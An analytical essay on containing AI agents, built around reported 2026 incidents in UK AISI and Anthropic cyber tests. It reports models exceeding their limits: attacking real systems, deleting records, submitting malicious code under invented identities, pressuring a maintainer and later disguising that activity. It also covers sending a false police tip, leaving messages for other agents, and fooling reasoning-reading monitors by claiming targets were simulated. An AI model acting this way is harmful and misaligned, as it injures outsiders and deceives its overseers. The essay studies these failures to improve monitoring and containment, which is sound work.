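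In 10 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5, a model Anthropic offers only to invited organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty". When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and followed them.

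The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. But AISI says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

The agents never broke out of the sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. The sandbox separated them from the rest of AISI, as intended, but not from other systems on the internet. We can therefore learn little from this case about whether a sealed sandbox would have contained them.

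The agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers and shut down every run within an hour. Ordinary network monitoring caught the misbehaviour, but up to three days late, and AISI had no monitor for following the runs in real time. It is now adding one, along with finer limits on network access, and has scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

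AISI's own set-up contributed to the incident. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no solution within the rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. A week before the incident, AISI had reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so it already knew that models would break minor rules.

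### Anthropic's own cyber tests

On 30 July Anthropic had reported three incidents of its own, and it later found a fourth. In each, the test environment was online by mistake, although the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The cyber safeguards were off in these incidents too.

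These incidents did affect outsiders. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped once it concluded the accounts were real. Its stopping may have been luck, because it carried on in most replays.

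Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. That seems right, and it supports the case for containment. But the company also admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on that one layer of defence.

The OpenAI agents that escaped earlier in July had no such opening and used a zero-day. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) draws the same contrast. Anthropic afterwards checked its recent internal evaluations and found that no model had broken out of its sandbox. Several had used set-up mistakes, but without compromising anything outside. This is mildly encouraging, though the finding comes from the company that built both the models and the sandbox.

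The record on detection is worse. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a batch, so the fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, at least six months later. That is longer than the 122-day median that Kutscher gives for spies. The runs involved took 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene.

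### Unintended actions on real websites

In October Anthropic described milder behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server through a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that should have required a token or a fee, and got round limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact minimal.

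In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the model as writing "I may have information regarding this case" and saying that it had seen someone matching the description. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

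The tip is a difficult case for the containment argument because the harmful part was a single step, submitting a form, which a defender had no chance to interrupt partway. Network logs wouldn't have helped much either, since they would have shown only a short message to a legitimate website. A monitor would have had to read the message and recognise that a language model couldn't have witnessed anything.

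Letting the agent read websites but not submit forms would have been a simple way to prevent the tip, and Shah and colleagues had suggested a restriction of that kind. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further and cut live web access for its internal evaluations. A company whose agent books travel or orders parts can't do the same, so it would have to approve particular sites or check each submission.

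### How willing agents are to cross a line

Containment is supposed to work whatever an agent's aims are. An operator still needs some idea of how often an agent will actually try to get past the barriers, and whether a clear instruction not to would prevent the attempt.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack on the open-source project with simulated tools, so no action could reach a real person. In long tasks, software periodically replaces an agent's history with a summary. Just before the malicious submission, the researchers inserted into this summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real.

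With about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Such an instruction is therefore worth giving, but it does not reliably prevent an attack. An operator would normally put it in the prompt, where it might have more effect.

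The replays also show that it is risky to rely on what an agent says about its own plans. Mythos 5 gave sound answers about the attack and then carried it out. Five other models often did the same, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did not.

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common the behaviour was. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason for not trying that appeared in its written reasoning in the other runs.

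| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
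| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The right-hand column shows that Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked too difficult, so obstacles do stop agents. But this also means that GPT-5.5's 0% is no proof of good intentions, and that a more capable model with the same habits would attack more often. OpenAI's models fit this pattern, with the attack rate rising from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

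Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Anthropic credits better training, and found in a separate test that adding exercises in good conduct reduced biased reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the newer models suspect that someone is testing their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Both explanations could be partly right.

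The rates depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's own simulation of the package incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, and Mythos 5 did so about 80% of the time. In AISI's challenges, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery 1% of the time or less. The ranking of old and new models is more reliable than any single percentage.

#### A deliberately weakened sandbox

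Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2, followed in November. When tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox, it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

A breach requires an agent that tries and a sandbox that fails:

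$$P(\text{breach}) = P(\text{agent tries}) \times P(\text{sandbox fails} \mid \text{agent tries})$$

A deliberately weakened sandbox makes escape attempts likely to succeed, so the test mainly measures how often a model tries. If the two test results are treated as the rates of trying, and a well-built sandbox fails in one attempt out of 1,000, Mythos 5 would get out about once in 2,600 runs and Mythos 5.2 about once in 32,000. The improvement is valuable, but the test doesn't measure how often a well-built sandbox fails, and that rate could be much higher than one in 1,000 for a model that is good at finding flaws.

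Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models. As a hypothetical example, if it had suspected a test in 90% of scenarios and committed no violations in them, its overall violation rate of 3.1% would mean a rate of 31% in the remaining scenarios, not much better than Mythos 5. The true effect of suspicion on its behaviour may be small, but the 3.1% rate alone can't rule out a large one.

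A model that suspects it is being tested for alignment tends to behave well, but one that states its targets are simulated may treat that as permission to attack them. This is a danger outside the laboratory too, because some models state that they are in a simulation even in real use.

### Behaviour analytics for agents

A company could treat an agent like an employee and look for departures from its usual conduct. The difficulty is that an agent's usual conduct varies so much. Suppose the valve maker's coding agent opens 2,000 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 3,000, because some tasks involve one file and others the whole program. If it somehow gained access to the valve drawings and opened 4,000 of them, its score would be

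$$z = \frac{4{,}000 - 2{,}000}{3{,}000} \approx 0.7$$

That is a normal day's activity, but it would be very unusual on the purchasing clerk's account. Speed isn't a useful warning sign either, because honest agents also work faster than people.

Comparing agents with their peers looks more promising, because a company can run hundreds of copies of one model on similar work. But the copies share the model's faults. About one in five of AISI's Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds, and a detector trained on all of them could learn to treat this as normal. Researchers' insider datasets simulate human employees, so a detector's good score on them is no evidence that it works on agents. Anthropic writes that its internal use of agents grew to a scale that "traditional access and monitoring approaches weren't built for".

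Volume is also a problem. After its first search missed an incident, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. People would have needed about 850 working years to review them at ten minutes each, so the company had to rely on one AI model to check the others. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious, so the base rate was tiny.

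Agents are easier to monitor than employees in one way: somebody has written down what they are supposed to be doing, so a monitor can compare each action with the task instead of with the agent's past behaviour. An agent assigned to fix the ordering system has no reason to open an account on a public website, so an alarm for that needs no baseline and should rarely go off by mistake. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to run monitors that are given the scope of the exercise and end any run that violates it.

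The agent's written reasoning can also provide evidence, but it can mislead a monitor that accepts it as true. Anthropic replayed its three main incidents to see which of its monitors would have caught them. New monitors that block actions live caught the behaviour reliably, and the cyber classifiers on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents. The automatic approval system in Claude Code would have blocked two. Monitors that read the reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims that everything was simulated led them to classify it as causing no real harm.

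Mythos 5's reasons for such claims were often poor. In AISI's replays, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. A monitor should therefore check these claims against what it can observe, such as the address at the other end of the connection.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which tested its monitors on incidents it already understood. Three incidents also can't show how often the monitors would interrupt honest work. AISI sells no monitoring product, so its evidence is more independent, though it too was investigating its own mistake. Both organisations have shared transcripts with METR, an outside evaluator, for review.

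### Which premises survive

The argument for containment assumes that an agent can act only through accounts, networks and tools, which still holds for today's agents. The serious attacks all went over an internet connection, and cutting it would have stopped them. But operators need to consider more than the accounts they issue, because Mythos 5 created its own on public websites and tried to act through the maintainer and other people's coding assistants. A much more capable agent would still need some channel to the outside, but its operators might not identify every one. AISI reports that in an April test, an open-source agent in its sandbox identified the organisation running it and one of the operators, despite countermeasures.

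The claim that an operator can limit and record what an agent does also holds today, but only if the operator checks that the limits are in place. AISI had chosen to allow internet access, and Anthropic wrongly believed that its partner had blocked it. The claim is doubtful for much more capable agents, because an operator can't fix a flaw that only the agent has found. The escape at OpenAI already involved such a flaw.

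Anthropic advises having a model try to escape from its sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access, before any real test. This is sensible, but a misaligned model could find a flaw and not report it. Unless a different model of similar ability does the searching, the check depends on the model's aims, and containment is supposed to work whatever those aims are.

The weakest premise is that serious harm takes several steps that the operator can block or notice. The attacks did take many steps, and the operators had records of them, but the operators took days to notice in one case and months in others. Live monitors could greatly shorten this delay for today's agents. A more capable agent might need fewer steps, or give more convincing false reasons for them.

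The remaining conclusion is that an operator can limit the harm an agent does without trusting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) still sets this standard for test environments, which must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Operators can realistically meet it today if the agent is in a sealed sandbox that holds nothing valuable. If the agent has live web access or controls important systems, the barriers limit only how bad the worst case can be. How often it happens depends on the agent's conduct and how quickly someone can stop it. With a much more capable agent, a good record would not be enough even for the sealed sandbox, and operators would need something closer to proof that it holds.
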